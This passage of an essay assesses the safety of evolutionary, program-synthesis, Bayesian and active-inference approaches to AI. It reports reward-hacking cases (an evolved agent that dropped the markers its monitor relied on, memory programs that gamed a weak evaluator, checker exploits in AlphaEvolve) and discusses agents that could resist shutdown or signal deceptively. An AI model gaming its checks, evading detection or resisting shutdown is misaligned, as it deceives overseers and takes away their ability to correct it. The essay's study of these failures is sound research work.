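Zhang and colleagues then had the system evolve a fix for imitated tool calls. Their code wrote special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a call. A perfect score was 2. One evolved agent legitimately reached 1.67. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes, because it had stopped writing the markers and the detector could no longer find imitated calls. Its instructions had said to leave the markers alone. The agents could not see the checking code in these runs, and such hacking was more common in runs where they could.

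In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolved programs had to discard 88% of a language model's working memory and choose which parts to keep. Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 for keeping everything, because both programs were keeping everything. A mutation had removed the few characters of code that shortened the list of parts to keep, and the evaluator didn't check the list's length. Once this was fixed, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the researchers' own best method scored 84.5. The mutation may have been an accident, but selection kept it because programs with it scored well.

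Mathematicians have seen similar behaviour in AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited gaps in the mathematicians' checks. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the checker tests only points a tenth of a unit apart, a function that dips below zero only between those points passes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintentional reward hacking when Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes for monitoring Gemini.

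### Does evolution cheat less than reinforcement learning?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) are "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking than gradient-based methods. Their evidence comes from training a language model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between an answer and the shortest correct answer. If the task is to name a primary colour and the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn full marks, while "Red is a primary color" loses 19 points.

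The experiment used two questions for training and eight others for testing, with four runs per setting. ES and GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, generated the same number of answers per question. When GRPO's optional penalty for straying from the original model was absent or very small, its models sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. ES had no such penalty, and its models never did this. The table shows the best settings of each method. A reward of 1 is perfect, and a larger drift means the model strayed further from the original.

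| Method | Penalty for straying | Reward | Drift | Nonsense answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| ES, smaller perturbations | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES, larger perturbations | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The averages leave out the models that cheated, so they don't show how often cheating occurred. The test also used only one model and one very simple reward. A modest penalty stopped GRPO from cheating, though Qiu and colleagues point out that the right size probably varies by task.

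Their plausible explanation is that ES improves the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model, so a trick that works only with exactly the right weights gains little. Suppose an honest model and all its altered copies score 8. A cheating model scores 10, but only one in five of its copies still cheats successfully and the rest score 2, for an average of 3.6. ES would move towards the honest model. But if nine in ten copies still cheated successfully, the average would be 9.2 and ES would move towards cheating. ES therefore protects only against fragile tricks. The Q*bert player that exploited the game's bug was itself trained with ES, which is hard to reconcile with the word "inherently".

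A larger comparison also found a difference, though a smaller one. Liu, Mou and colleagues (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, 2026) built simulations of real regulations, such as rules on share trading, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then rewarded a language model for good outcomes without telling it to look for loopholes. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. An evolutionary search, in which the same model combined and altered earlier strategies without changing its weights, found 53% with the same number of attempts. Sampling many answers and keeping the best found 54%.

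Most of the ability to find loopholes was therefore already in the model, and any search that rewarded outcomes brought it out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the problem comes from capable models optimising imperfect measures, not from particular training choices.

### What natural selection did to human goals

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without an engineer computing gradients. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a pessimistic lesson from it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection applied one simple criterion, leaving more copies of one's genes. It produced people who mostly don't care about that criterion and for most of history had never heard of it. They want sex, sweet food, status and love, which used to lead to descendants. Once people were clever enough to invent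 contraception, they could satisfy these desires without having children, and learning about genetics did not make them want to spread their genes. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of the replacement level. If a simple, consistent criterion produced a general intelligence with different goals, training on a score could do so too, and the difference might appear only once the system was capable enough to change its surroundings.

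Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this compares the wrong things. Natural selection adjusted genes, which set up a learning process with innate rewards, and each person's values then grew out of a lifetime of learning. Evolution is therefore more like an engineer choosing a network's design and reward function than like training the network. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour on every batch of examples. Engineers can also see a system misbehave in a new situation, add examples of that situation and train again. Natural selection could not prepare people for contraception before it existed, and it needs many generations to respond now.

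The reply identifies a real difference, but it is strongest for gradient training and gives much less reassurance about replacing gradients with evolution. A population of networks would closely resemble the human case if they learned during their lifetimes and selection acted only on each network's final score. The poison experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe was a small system of this kind. The researchers selected for networks that could learn what was edible, but got networks that just reversed their previous choice and would have done no better than chance once the order of the items became random.

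Human evolution is a single example, so neither side can use it to estimate a probability. It proves that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but doesn't show how often this happens. Pope's argument also doesn't establish what a trained system will do in situations its engineers never thought to include in training.

### Can people read what the system has learned?

Supporters of program synthesis say the programs it produces are safer because people can read them. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's reasoning as "100% human-readable". The cheating cases partly support this claim. Reading the code showed exactly why the memory programs kept everything, and Sakana AI credits the archive, which records every change, with exposing the missing markers. Finding a comparable flaw among a network's billions of weights would be far harder.

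But in the memory experiment, the researchers read the code because the score was suspiciously close to perfect. A cheating program with a slightly lower score might have escaped attention. People are also poor at spotting carefully hidden flaws. The Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, rewarded programmers for code that looked innocent but did something harmful.

Programs also become harder to read as search continues. Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs AlphaEvolve evolves to search for mathematical objects are not easy to interpret, though the objects themselves are. In the Gemini work, an early evolved probe was a simple variation on a standard design, but one from the end of the run had complicated gating and regularisation. Large libraries add to the difficulty. If a program calls ten library functions, each of which calls ten more, which each call another ten, a reader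 may have to check 1,110 definitions to understand it.

Even a complete description of a system may not explain how it works. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart, and its wiring diagram was readable. But when he switched off the parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those parts influenced the rest electromagnetically.

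No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people find planted flaws more easily in learned programs than in neural networks of equal ability. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, and it would measure the benefit that supporters assume.

### Do Bayesian agents know when they are wrong?

A Bayesian learner's beliefs are probabilities, so in principle it can stop or consult a person when it is unsure. The system tested on CodeARC used its uncertainty to choose its questions, and its results suggest that this can be useful.

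The main objection is that these probabilities are only as good as the list of hypotheses. If the true value of w is 3.5, the learner that considered only w = 1, 2 or 3 becomes almost certain that w = 3 after seeing the points (2, 7) and (10, 35). For an input of 10, it then expects an output near 30 and gives an output of 35 or more a probability of about 0.6%, though this happens half the time. More data makes it even more certain that w = 3.

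The same problem applies to uncertainty about what people want. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a machine in an assistance game may ignore an instruction to shut down if its model of human preferences contains errors. This is a theoretical result, and no experiment seems to have tested whether Bayesian agents recognise dangerous mistakes more often than neural networks of similar ability.

### Would a copied neocortex want anything?

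Jeff Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that fears of machines seizing power confuse the neocortex, which learns a model of the world, with the older regions beneath it, which supply hunger, fear and ambition. In his view, a machine that copied only the neocortex would understand the world without wanting to survive or dominate. Some biological evidence supports this division. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, drink, play and mate, so these drives don't depend on it.

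The objection is that a machine with no goals would do nothing useful, and Hawkins accepts that designers would have to supply some. A machine with a goal and a good model of the world has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without an innate fear of death, because it couldn't reach the goal if it were off. Monty already has a harmless goal, telling objects apart, but the experiments on household objects don't show how such a system would behave if its goals conflicted with people's.

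### Would active-inference agents cooperate?

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston and colleagues at VERSES make the more ambitious claim that networks of agents that try to reduce their surprise at a shared world, including people, should converge on a common understanding and cooperate. They reason that such agents benefit from sharing their beliefs. In a later simulation by Friston and others, agents that each saw only part of a scene resolved their uncertainty about the rest by communicating.

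Agents that agree about the facts can still compete for resources. Suppose two agents both know where the last charged battery is, and each has preferences that give holding it a probability of 90%. An agent's surprisal is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, if it holds the battery and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if it doesn't. Both will try to take the battery, and either would gain by telling the other that it was somewhere else.

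Lehman and colleagues describe a similar result from Sara Mitri and colleagues, who evolved robots that could shine a blue light while looking for food and avoiding poison. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was. When they competed, some evolved to signal at the poison instead, and others parked behind the food so that their rivals couldn't see the light. These robots did not use active inference, but they shared a world and a means of communication, and whether they cooperated depended on how they were selected.

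Designers of active-inference agents would therefore need to write preferences that take other agents' interests into account. This is as hard as writing a good reward function, although the preferences are stated explicitly, so people can inspect them. AXIOM's preferences were the points in each game, so a scoring bug like the one in Q*bert would probably attract it too. Nobody seems to have published a test of an active-inference agent in a game with a known loophole. Gameworld would suit such a test because its designers could add a loophole.
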